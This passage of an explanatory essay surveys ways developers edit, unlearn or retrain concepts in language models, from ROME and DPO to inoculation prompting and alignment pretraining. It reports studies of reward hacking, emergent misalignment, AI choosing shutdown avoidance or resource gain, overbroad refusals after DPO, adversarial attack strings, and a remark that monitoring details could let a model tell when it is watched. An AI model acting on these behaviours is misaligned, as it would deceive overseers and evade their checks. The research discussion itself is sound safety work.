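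The engineer runs a few sentences that contain each name and averages the activations at the name's last token. Let h_f be the average for the concept to forget, h_t the average for its replacement, and v_f what the chosen layer's neurons add for the first name. The new value is

v_r = v_f + (h_t − h_f)

Replacing v_f with v_r changes the activations from h_f to h_f − v_f + v_r, which equals h_t. To write this into the weights, the engineer uses a matrix P that deletes the part of any key that ordinary text uses, estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. With k as the key for "Stephen King", the formula for the change to the weights simplifies to

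ΔW = (v_r − v_f) kᵀP / (1 + kᵀPk)

An ordinary key q satisfies Pq = 0, so its output does not change. The output for k itself moves only part of the way to v_r, for example 90% of the way if kᵀPk is 9. ROME's formula reaches its target exactly but changes the outputs for other keys more.

Ye and colleagues tested ROCR on 200 famous people. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that Llama 3 8B Instruct gave to the correct answer.

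| Question | Original | Gradient ascent | DPO | ROCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten person: direct question | 46.1 | 26.5 | 23.5 | 13.1 |
| Forgotten person: fill in the blank | 77.5 | 39.5 | 56.3 | 31.3 |
| Forgotten person: multiple choice | 71.5 | 57.2 | 68.3 | 54.0 |
| Forgotten person: answer spelled out letter by letter | 42.5 | 36.3 | 37.5 | 30.3 |
| Retained knowledge: direct question | 58.9 | 53.9 | 39.4 | 56.8 |

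ROCR worked best on all four kinds of question and took 21 seconds per person, compared with 40 minutes for DPO. When asked to complete a sentence calling Stephen King the "King of", the model answered "REAL ESTATE". It also named *The Art of the Deal* as his first novel.

Yet the edited model still gave the correct option in multiple-choice questions a probability of 54%, about twice the level of guessing. The later layers keep their facts about King, and a question that lists his profession or his books may activate them despite the redirection. Redirection also makes the model produce confident falsehoods about a real person, which a refusal avoids. Ye and colleagues also tried redirecting the name to random noise and to a vector that produces refusals. Both reduced correct answers. The refusal version did better than ordinary ROCR on some kinds of question, but its success varied more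 with the form of the question.

ROCR is meant for dangerous concepts, but a famous person is an easier target than a weapon. A person has a name, and the engineer can intercept the concept at the last token of that name. A user can ask about a toxin without naming it, by describing the symptoms it should cause, and the prompt then contains no such token.

### Changing what a recognised request leads to

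Editing a model's stored facts does not necessarily change what the model does with them. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* gives the example of a chatbot that should not help people find poisonous mushrooms. Even if the developer scrambles every stored fact about where such mushrooms grow, a chatbot that aims to get people poisoned can still tell a user that foraging is easy and that warnings are exaggerated. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements of actions, but a model edited to call theft wrong might still help with a theft, because the judgement and the help are different outputs.

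Preference training changes the behaviour itself. In DPO, each example has a request x, a preferred reply a and a rejected reply b. Let r(a) be the probability of a after training divided by its probability before, and r(b) the same ratio for b. The loss is

−ln σ(β[ln r(a) − ln r(b)])

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly a change counts. Suppose the request is for help with manipulating a grandparent, a is a refusal and b is a script for the phone call. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the refusal from 1% to 60% and lowers the script from 50% to 5%, the ratios become 60 and 0.1. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.42.

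This loss doesn't refer to the concept of manipulation, so training doesn't directly push the model to erase it. If the data also contain harmless requests whose preferred reply is an answer, the model has to keep some way of recognising harm to tell the two kinds of request apart, although this could be a crude one, such as detecting certain words. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that DPO left the toxic vectors in GPT-2 in place.

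When all the training examples favor refusal, a model can learn to refuse too broadly. Ye and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 to prefer a refusal to an informative answer about each forgotten person. The probability of correct answers to direct questions fell by about half, but it hardly changed for multiple-choice questions, so the model still contained the facts. Correct answers to direct questions about retained knowledge also fell by a third, and the researchers saw some of the edited models refuse questions unrelated to the forgotten people. Training had apparently linked refusal partly to the person and partly to the form of a direct question.

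### Asking for the trait during training

A developer may want a model to learn one thing from a dataset without learning an unwanted trait that comes with it. Inoculation prompting is a way to do this by asking for the unwanted trait in an instruction added to the training examples. The developer leaves the replies unchanged and removes the instruction after training.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the method in *Inoculation Prompting* with mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits when fine-tuned on these answers. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out at test time, the model answered in English, still often in capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, the model stopped using capitals but still often answered in Spanish. In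 another dataset, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without an added instruction, the trained model replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the researchers added the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half, the trained model reliably replied in French.

The method seems to work because training changes a model less when the model already gives the reply a high probability. For a trait with probability p, the loss is −ln p, and a training step pushes up the score behind that probability with a force of 1 − p. If the model initially gives Spanish and capitals a probability of 0.01 each, training pushes both with a force of 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability of Spanish to 0.98, the force on Spanish falls to 0.02 while the force on capitals stays at 0.99. The model's general tendency to speak Spanish hardly needs to change,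 because the model already follows the instruction to speak it.

Tan and colleagues applied this to emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow from narrow training. Their three datasets contained insecure code, reward hacking and unusual tastes in art and music. The same instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", almost eliminated the broad misalignment from all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Neither an instruction about writing code that did not mention flaws nor a meaningless string of characters had this effect. So the meaning of the instruction matters, not just the difference between the prompts in training and use.

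In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on flawed training data. In one experiment, they trained Qwen 2 7B, which had not been instruction-tuned, on programming solutions that were all reward hacks. Each hard-coded the answer to the one test shown in the prompt. The researchers added instructions to write code that would pass only that test. With two of the four instructions, the trained model produced more correct solutions than it had before this training. It could still learn the format and syntax of code from the hacks.

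In three other experiments, the method reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Wichers and colleagues also measured the correlation between how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training and how well it prevented the model from learning that behaviour. It was 0.57 for reward hacking in the Mixtral model, 0.57 for flattery, 0.69 for toxicity and 0.90 for the restaurant reviews. This is roughly what the explanation above predicts, since training has less to change when the instruction already brings out more of the behaviour.

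Qwen 2 fits this pattern less well, because none of the instructions brought out any reward hacking in it before training, yet they still reduced how much reward hacking it learned. An instruction might make a hack more likely without making it common enough to show up in samples, or it might start to work only once training has taught the model to follow instructions. Small differences in wording also had large effects. Telling a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced flattery much more than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

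The method also has side effects. In GPT-4.1, the instruction about Spanish made the model learn capitals less strongly, though this did not happen in a smaller Qwen model. Inoculation changes when the unwanted trait appears but leaves the model able to produce it, so prompts can still elicit it. Tan and colleagues found that even an instruction to write secure code could bring misalignment back in models they had trained on insecure code with inoculation, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports similar results under harmless system prompts.

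### Blocking a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, also prevents training from strengthening a trait, but it acts on the activations and leaves the training data unchanged. The developer first finds a feature direction for the unwanted concept, for instance with a sparse autoencoder. If u is that direction, with length 1, the method replaces the activations h during fine-tuning with

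h′ = h − (h·u)u

During fine-tuning, the projection keeps the later layers from receiving anything along u. Strengthening the concept along u therefore cannot lower the loss, so training does not push the weights in that direction. After fine-tuning, the developer stops the projection, and the model can use u again.

Suppose a model can produce bad medical advice through a general villainous persona of strength *p* or through a narrow medical habit of strength *b*. Both start at 0, and training pushes their sum to 1. Gradient descent raises both equally, so each ends at ½, and the persona also affects answers to questions unrelated to medicine. If the developer blocks the persona's direction during training, *p* stays at 0 and *b* rises to 1, so the model learns the habit without the persona.

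Blocking a direction during training works only if the model has another way to learn the task. If bad advice depends entirely on the persona, blocking the persona leaves training with nothing to strengthen. This seems to have happened in Nadaf's experiment, where erasing a persona subspace during fine-tuning prevented both the broad misalignment and the narrow behaviour. The developer also has to know the unwanted direction in advance, whereas an inoculation prompt needs only a description in words. Because concepts are entangled, blocking one direction also blocks part of other concepts during training.

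Inoculation and concept ablation both reduce the pressure on a model to strengthen the trait during training, the first by supplying the trait and the second by withholding it. Neither method is meant to delete the concept.

### Teaching a new link through documents

A developer may instead want to *add* an association, such as a link between being an AI assistant and warning users about manipulation. Synthetic document fine-tuning does this with text that resembles pretraining data. The developer writes a short description of a world in which the association holds and breaks it into specific facts. Another language model lists documents that might exist in that world, such as news reports, textbook chapters and forum threads, and writes many versions of each. Some discuss the association directly, while others mention it in passing as common knowledge. After checking the documents for contradictions,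 the developer trains the model to predict their text token by token.

The variety of the documents addresses a weakness of ROME, which changes a statement in one direction only. Some of the thousands of documents can describe assistants warning about manipulation, and others can describe a warning and attribute it to an assistant. But the developer does not calculate which weights should change, and has to test the model to find out what it learned. The documents also do not remove the pretraining text that taught the model something different, and the old association may persist alongside the new one.

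Tan and colleagues ran a related experiment with chat examples instead of documents. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model to reply in capitals when its prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then trained it on Spanish answers written in capitals, using these two sentences as inoculation prompts. "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, so the link the model had learned affected what it learned from later training. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than an explicit instruction to use capitals, although the model had been taught both links in the same way.

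The table lists the link that each method changes, when developers apply it and what the model can still represent.

| Method | What the developer edits | When | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | The link from a subject to one attribute | After training, by calculation | The subject, the old attribute and the reverse statement |
| Editing an answer to a refusal | The link from a question to its answer | After training | The subject and often the answer, which other wordings may recover |
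| Concept redirection (ROCR) | The link from a name to a concept | After training, by calculation | Facts about the old concept, which other clues can reach |
| Preference training (DPO) | The link from a recognised request to a reply | After pretraining | Recognition of the request and the knowledge needed to fulfil it |
| Inoculation prompting | The link from a narrow task to a broader trait | During fine-tuning | The trait, which some prompts still bring out |
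| Concept ablation fine-tuning | The link from a narrow task to a trait with a known direction | During fine-tuning | The direction, which works again after training |
| Synthetic document fine-tuning | Links between the concepts in a claim | During midtraining or fine-tuning | The concepts and possibly the old association |

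## When is it better to keep the concept and change its associations?

A developer has two main reasons to keep an unwanted concept in a model. The model may need it for something useful, such as recognising a threat or a fraud, and removing it may damage other concepts represented in the same space. The most direct evidence on both points comes from pretraining, where researchers can train one model with a kind of text and another without it, then compare the two. Omitting the text is the most thorough way to keep a concept out of a model, because there is nothing to unlearn afterwards.

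### Filtering out toxic text

Many developers filter insults, threats and obscenities out of web text before pretraining. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested how this affects models with 1.5 billion parameters. They scored each document with Perspective API, a classifier of toxic comments, deleted the documents above a chosen score and pretrained a model on the rest. The most heavily filtered models wrote the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at identifying toxicity. The researchers fine-tuned every model on the same labelled examples before testing identification, but this did not make up for what pretraining had left out. The models pretrained with an inverse filter, which deleted the *least* toxic documents, identified toxicity best on every dataset.

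Filtering also made the models worse at unrelated tasks. The strictest filter removed 39% of the data and lowered average performance on question answering by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues note that having less data may explain the drop. But the inverse filter also removed about 8% of the data, and average performance rose by 1.7%. Another explanation is that toxic text is often good in other respects. Books contained more profanity than any other source they studied, and their quality classifier also rated books highly.

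A developer may be able to avoid some of this loss by rewriting toxic passages instead of deleting whole documents. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), rewriting made models much less toxic and had a negligible effect on their performance in other tasks. The rewritten text was somewhat less varied and sometimes lost the sarcasm or emotional force of the original. If rewriting usually works this well, preserving general ability is a weak reason to train on toxic text. The better reasons are that a model may have to recognise such text, and that developers may find a well-learned concept easier to control later.

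### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the second of these reasons by adding toxic text to the pretraining data. They started from Lee and colleagues' finding that preference training bypasses a model's toxic vectors but leaves them in place. They reasoned that if later training cannot eliminate the concept, the developer might as well make it distinct enough to target easily.

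They measured distinctness with a number for each feature, its entanglement:

E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other features j

Here each v is a feature direction of length 1, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. The absolute value matters because opposite directions interfere with each other as much as similar ones do. If red, green and blue are 120 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If red and blue are instead 20 degrees apart, and green is 80 degrees from one and 100 degrees from the other, green's entanglement falls to 0.17 and that of red and blue rises to 0.94. An engineer could then edit green with little effect on the other two colours, but could hardly edit red without changing blue.

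The researchers trained tiny language models on sequences from three generators to test whether more data gives a concept a more distinct direction. Each generator cycled through the same four symbols by its own rules, which made 12 features for a space of four dimensions. By the bound on total overlap given earlier, the squared overlaps of 12 directions in four dimensions add up to at least 12 × 8/4 = 24. There are 132 ordered pairs, so at least one pair must have an overlap of at least √(24/132), or about 0.43. Typical entanglement in the trained models was about 0.8, well above this minimum. When one generator supplied less data than the others, its features were more entangled than theirs. The difference shrank as its share of the data grew.

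The researchers then pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on clean text from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, training two models at each step. This design avoids the problem in the filtering experiments, where removing toxic text also reduced the total amount of training text.

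As the share of 4chan text grew, the models became better at identifying toxic statements. The researchers also trained a separate probe on each attention head, one of the parallel units in a layer's attention. With 25% 4chan text, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average than with none, and more of them were highly accurate. The average difference is small, but the steering method they used next acts only on the heads with the most accurate probes. They did not compute entanglement for Olmo-1B, so the findings from the tiny models are a plausible but unproven explanation of the later results.

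The steering method, inference-time intervention, shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model writes. The table compares models trained on clean data with those trained on data containing 10% 4chan text. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and come from completions of prompts in two test sets, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

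| Pretraining data | Steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

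Without steering, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. Weak steering reduced its Toxigen score by two thirds, compared with about an eighth for the clean model. The two steered models had nearly the same loss, with a difference of 0.02, which means that the model with the higher loss gave the correct next token a probability about 2% lower, on a geometric average.

The advantage is less clear when the steering is stronger. On Real Toxicity Prompts, medium steering of the 4chan model gave a toxicity score of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and strong steering of the clean model gave 13.3 at 2.88, a similar trade-off between toxicity and loss. Strong steering of the 4chan model almost eliminated toxicity on Toxigen, but it nearly halved the average probability of the correct next token.

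Toxic pretraining data also helped some methods that change the weights. After DPO, the Toxigen score was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the model pretrained with 10% 4chan text. After supervised fine-tuning, the scores were 39.3 and 37.6, so the benefit depends a lot on the method. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with strings of characters optimised to draw out harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. Without steering, they succeeded at least 80% of the time on both.

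Raising the share of toxic text beyond 10% made the steered models more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered clean model. The best share for a larger model could be quite different, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find it by experiment. Unfiltered web data may already contain enough toxic text, in which case adding more would only do harm. Steering only suppresses the toxic behaviour, and without it the model trained on 4chan is more toxic than the clean one, so this recipe is suitable only where a company controls how the model runs.

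### Marking bad text

A developer can also keep toxic text in the data and mark it as bad. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compares this approach, called conditional training, with filtering. A classifier scores the sentences in the pretraining data, and the developer puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each sentence. The model learns to predict both the markers and the sentences. When people use the model, the developer starts each text with the "good" marker.

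Suppose 10 of every 100 sentences in the data are insults, and the classifier catches nine of them. If the developer deletes those nine, one of the remaining 91 sentences is an insult, so the model learns to produce insults about 1.1% of the time. If the developer instead gives the nine a "bad" marker and the other 91 a "good" marker, a model that starts from the "good" marker also produces insults about 1.1% of the time. But this model has learned from all ten insults rather than just one, and it associates nine of them with the "bad" marker.

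Korbak and colleagues tested this on models with 124 million parameters. The average toxicity of the text was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, on a scale where 1 is certainly toxic. They also compared the methods on avoiding personal information and following a style guide for Python code. Filtering came first or second at reducing the unwanted text in all three tasks, but it reduced general ability more than any other method in the last two. They measured general ability by how closely a model's predictions matched those of a much larger one. Conditional training gave the better balance overall, though filtering did better at following the style guide and on a test of writing working code.

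The markers worked best when the model saw them from the beginning of training. For personal information, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with markers throughout training and 0.0018 when the researchers introduced them halfway. This suggests that an association is easier to form while the model is learning the concept than to change afterwards. Markers also let anyone who can put the "bad" marker in front of a text ask for the material the developer wanted to avoid. None of the methods withstood a determined attacker. When the researchers used another language model to search for harmful prompts, it was still finding worse ones after ten rounds.

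Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, applied the idea to a 1.7-billion-parameter model and added context to the harmful text. One web page in their data described a postcard of a lynching in Minnesota without explaining or condemning the killings. They had a language model rewrite the page as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were and why people committed them. They also turned some harmful pages into requests that an assistant declines, wrote moral lessons, and scattered a warning marker through harmful text. While the finished model writes, a search procedure drops any continuation that makes the marker likely to come next. Together, these measures reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 8.4%, but the model also refused harmless requests somewhat more often.

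A later experiment is more informative about filtering, because Maini and colleagues changed so much at once. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained four models of the same size on safe text and added the rewritten and marked material at the start, after 20% of training, after 60% or never. Under ordinary sampling, the model that saw only safe text was the least safe of the four before any further training. Adding the material after 20% or 60% gave the safest models. Adding it at the start made harmful and safe text easiest to separate with a probe, and worked best with the search procedure that relies on the warning marker.

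This result counts against filtering, but it does not isolate the effect of training on harmful material. The model trained only on safe text also had no examples of an assistant refusing requests, which may be why it was less safe. A fairer comparison would train two models on the safe text and the refusals, and add the harmful material in context for only one of them.

### Documents about AI

Pretraining data also contain novels, news reports and research about AI systems that lie to people or resist being shut down. As described earlier, Alex Turner worried that such text might teach a model to associate being an AI with this behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on datasets that differed only in their text about AI.

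The researchers first wrote 4,174 questions, each putting an AI in a difficult situation and offering two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful either to the developers' specification or to its own values. The misaligned action always has some practical appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers also had language models write documents about AI systems in similar situations, including news articles, textbook chapters and film plots. One set of documents showed the AI choosing the aligned action, and the other showed the misaligned one. The remaining 1,503 questions had no matching documents.

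Each model was then trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first used ordinary data. The second used data filtered by keyword to remove most discussion of AI. The filter removed about 9% of the documents, and other documents were repeated to fill the gap. The last two each used ordinary data plus one of the sets of new documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

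| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the first model's 45% does not show a firm preference for misconduct. Filtering improved the results by 14 percentage points on the first group of questions and 18 on the second. Adding documents about aligned AI helped far more, even though that model was also trained on all the ordinary stories about dangerous machines. A model trained with both the filter and the added documents did about as well as the one with the documents alone, so removing the old material seems to have made little difference once the new association was there.

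This may be because many of the documents describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and decides against it. A model trained on them still learns what it would mean to deceive a developer, but in these stories the AI considers it and chooses to be honest. The filtered model was trained on almost no text about such situations, and Tice and colleagues suspect that it does not understand what is at stake in them.

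The fall from 40% to 6% on questions without matching documents shows that the model learned more than a list of answers. However, one language model wrote all the questions in the same format and on related subjects, so this is a fairly easy test of generalisation. Choosing the better of two described actions is also much easier than behaving well during a long task. The researchers acknowledge that their models are too weak for a more realistic test, and they could afford to train each version only once.

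The effect persisted after ordinary later training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on about two million conversations and then applied DPO. When prompted to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model also trained on documents about aligned AI. A model trained on these documents only in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining scored 15.2% after the later training, close to the 13.2% of the model trained on them throughout. The later training did not include the kinds of reinforcement learning that large companies now use. OpenAI has since run its own test with the documents.

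Oddly, after the same later training, the model trained on extra documents about *misaligned* AI was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues connect this with the 4chan experiment, where more exposure to bad text made the bad behaviour easier to train away. The result comes from only one model, but it is the second case of this pattern.

Training on the documents about aligned AI lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by a modest 2 to 4 percentage points, and it did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. Teaching the models to associate being an AI with acting well evidently did not break their separate association between insecure code or bad advice and a malicious persona.

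Filtering has a drawback that these tests do not measure. One of the researchers does not expect to recommend it, because a model trained on nothing about misaligned AI would understand the subject poorly. It would be of little help to people who study AI safety or to an official who asks about the risks. The paper makes an exception for some technical details. A model trained on exact descriptions of how developers monitor its written reasoning could use them to work out when it is being monitored, so it may be better to filter those out.

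### Noticing deception

Deception is harder to study in this way because, unlike toxic language, it has no typical vocabulary. "Your parcel is at the depot, and the delivery fee is two pounds" may be a true message or the start of a fraud. To tell which, a model has to take into account what is true, what the reader will believe and what the sender gains if the reader is wrong. A model that could not represent a deliberately created false belief would have to treat the message as true or rely on crude signs, such as spelling mistakes.

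Keeping a model's concept of deception matters more as models act for people. An assistant that reads a user's email, compares offers or negotiates with a seller will meet many attempts to mislead it, and it will fail its user if it cannot detect them. Monitoring also depends on the model having the relevant concepts. Latent Guard, for instance, uses a chat model's own signal for harmfulness, so it would not work if the developer had removed that signal. A similar detector for deception would need the model to represent when it is deceiving.

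A developer could remove the concept of deception from the main model and use a separate classifier to screen incoming messages for it. This may be enough for simple frauds. But a classifier that processes one message at a time can miss a deception spread over a long negotiation, in which every statement is true but the selection of facts misleads. To catch it, the classifier would need to understand the negotiation about as well as the main model does, and the developer would then have to worry about what the classifier might do with its understanding of deception.

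It is also unclear whether anyone could remove deception from a network. Recalling the capital of France may depend on a few places in the network, but deceiving someone combines at least four abilities that each have many honest uses: knowing what is true, thinking of plausible alternatives, modelling what another person believes, and choosing words that will change that belief.

Suppose a model represents the four abilities as four directions at right angles, and deception is only an equal mixture of them. Deception then has a cosine of 0.5 with each ability, and erasing everything along its direction removes a quarter of each ability's squared length. If all four are active at equal strength, the result is zero, just as an equal mix of green and blue vanished when the engineer erased red. The edit therefore removes deception along with anything else that uses all four abilities equally.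 Writing a good multiple-choice question, for example, requires the right answer, some tempting wrong ones, an idea of what pupils wrongly believe and wording that does not give the answer away. If it uses these abilities equally, the model could no longer represent this task after the edit.

The teacher and the fraudster differ in what they want the other person to believe. If a model's abilities are arranged anything like this, there is no separate piece to remove, so the developer has to change the link between these abilities and the aim they serve. A real model may well also have a feature for deception, since Vetter and colleagues found features for deception and manipulation in several models. Erasing that feature could stop the model from labelling a plan as deceptive but leave it able to carry out the plan, which would be the worst outcome for anyone trying to monitor it.

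The case for keeping the concept of deception rests more on argument than on experiment. The toxicity results support one step of the argument by showing that less exposure to a bad behaviour can make a model worse at recognising it. They offer less evidence about how to break the link. A model with an edited link would also keep much of its skill at deceiving.

### Knowledge that serves both sides

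Developers know which behaviour is unwanted when they target deception, but an answer that draws on dual-use knowledge can be welcome or dangerous depending on who receives it. A description of a flaw in a web server helps an administrator to repair it and an intruder to exploit it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus to escape the immune system.

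Removal treats a vaccine researcher and an attacker alike, because the knowledge is gone before either of them asks. An association edit can in principle do better by making the answer depend on the context. But the context normally comes from the user, and an attacker can claim to work on vaccines as easily as a researcher can. An attacker can also split a harmful request into ordinary questions, none of which a model would have reason to refuse. Training a model to judge intentions from the conversation therefore solves only part of the problem.

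Wybitul proposes leaving the knowledge in the model and supplying the missing context from outside the conversation, with the surrounding system controlling who gets access. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories, each with its own proof that a user must provide before receiving answers. For moderately risky biology, this could be an identity check, and for the riskiest material, a certificate that the user may work with dangerous organisms.

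Whether keeping a concept is better than removing it depends partly on how much harm an attacker could do with it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask a question about viruses and one of them is planning an attack. Count the benefit of answering an honest user as 1 and the expected harm of answering the attacker as 2,000. Answering everyone gives 999 − 2,000 = −1,001, and removing the knowledge gives 0. A check that lets through 90% of honest users and 10% of attackers gives about 899 − 200 = 699, the best result of the three. If the harm is above about 9,000, removal is best because the expected harm from attackers who pass the check exceeds the benefit to honest users. If it is below about 111, answering everyone is best.

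The burden on ordinary users could be light. Wybitul estimates that requiring a check for every question related to pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But nobody has tested the proposed scheme as a whole. It would link people's names to their questions, and it could exclude researchers in countries that do not issue the right certificates. It also needs a classifier to identify each answer's category, and an attacker may be able to disguise the answer if the classifier is weaker than the model it monitors.

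The proposal also suggests a way to combine the two aims. The developer would unlearn the sensitive knowledge in the main model, then distil that model into a new one with a small separate module for each category, such as virology. Only the virology module would hold the dangerous knowledge, and the system would stop the answer whenever that module became active for an unauthorized user. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge in it. No one has built such a model. It would work only if the knowledge could be confined to its module, and the evidence on entanglement gives some reason to doubt that it could.

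## Why is it hard to change an association for good?

An association edit is worth making only if it still works when people reword their questions, argue with the model or train it further. This is harder than making it work once, because the edit deliberately leaves the concept in place, along with much of the mechanism that linked it to the old behaviour.

### Old answers that return

Suppose an engineer edits a model so that it completes "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump" instead of "Joe Biden". If the prompt first asks whether Joe Biden is the president, the edited model may still complete the sentence with "Joe Biden". Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this failure superficial editing. They tested seven editors on Llama 3 8B Instruct, placing one of three prefixes before the sentence to be completed: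 a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, or a question that contains it. The table gives the results for three of the editors, in percent.

| Editor | New answer, no prefix | Old answer after a Wikipedia summary | Old answer after repetition | Old answer after a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| ROME | 100 | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

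These percentages can help compare editors but can't show how often a typical edit would fail, because the researchers built the test set from cases that met their definition of a superficial edit. With the Wikipedia prefix, the old answer returned least often after edits by fine-tuning and MEND, the two of the seven editors that did the most damage to neighbouring facts. It returned most often, in over 70% of cases, after edits by AlphaEdit and PMET, which best preserved neighbouring facts. A precise edit changes little else in the network, so it seems to leave intact other parts that can still produce the old answer.

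To locate those parts, Xie and colleagues ran each edited model with and without the prefix and copied activations from the first run into the second. In the early layers, at the last token of the subject, the prefix weakened the new answer but hardly strengthened the old one. The old answer came mainly from certain attention heads in the later layers, which added it at the last token of the prompt. ROME does not change any attention heads. When the researchers switched off the heads that pointed most clearly to the old answer in a Llama model edited with ROME, the probability of the old answer fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, but that of the new answer rose only from 16.5% to 20.7%, so these heads explain part of the failure.

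However, every prefix names or describes the old answer, so the heads may be copying it from the prompt instead of recalling it. Repeating another politician's name would help separate the two explanations. Still, Xie and colleagues found similar heads in models that had supposedly unlearned a fact. They split the heads' output into separate directions and removed the 10% that contributed most to the forgotten answer, which lowered its probability from 54% to 29%.

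### Facts whose consequences do not follow

An edit can also fail because related facts do not change with it. If bakers normally baked cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, their ovens would wear out sooner and their kitchens would need different safety rules. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested whether models draw such conclusions from false facts. They gave Llama 3.3 70B Instruct 24 false facts, one at a time, using a persuasive system prompt, AlphaEdit or synthetic document fine-tuning. For each fact, the fine-tuning used 40,000 generated documents about it and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

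In the cake example, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, without mentioning the false temperature. In such tasks, the prompt and the documents both led models to use the false facts, except some of the most implausible. AlphaEdit generally failed to do this, even though the researchers had split each false story into single-sentence edits to cover all of it. It often established one aspect of a story without the others.

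Changing an association for good is hard partly because a false fact does not determine all its consequences. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, a year on Earth might have a different length, or something else might keep it the same. A list of edited links does not specify which, but the description of the imagined world on which a set of synthetic documents is based can.

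### How deep does an implanted belief go?

A model can use a false fact in ordinary tasks and still abandon it when someone disputes it. Slocum and colleagues therefore told the edited models, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the false fact over four turns. Models given a persuasive prompt often gave up the fact, while models trained on documents mostly kept it. The document-trained models sometimes tried to persuade Claude, citing details from the imagined world. Asking a reasoning model to think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference.

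*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a compromise that keeps a fact in the prompt but trains the model on documents that teach it to treat facts in that part of the prompt as true. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but in long arguments the models still abandoned the fact more than models trained on documents about a single fact did. The comparison is uneven because the single-fact models learned from 10,000 documents each, while the compromise used 200 to 500 documents per fact.

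The implanted beliefs were weakest where they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on documents about the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but it still identified the law as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues also checked whether the difference shows up inside a model. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 ordinary facts. They then trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on all but one of the subjects, and tested each probe on the subject left out. The probes correctly identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false but failed on the most plausible ones, including all the false claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. In those cases the original training had given the model little or nothing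 for the documents to override.

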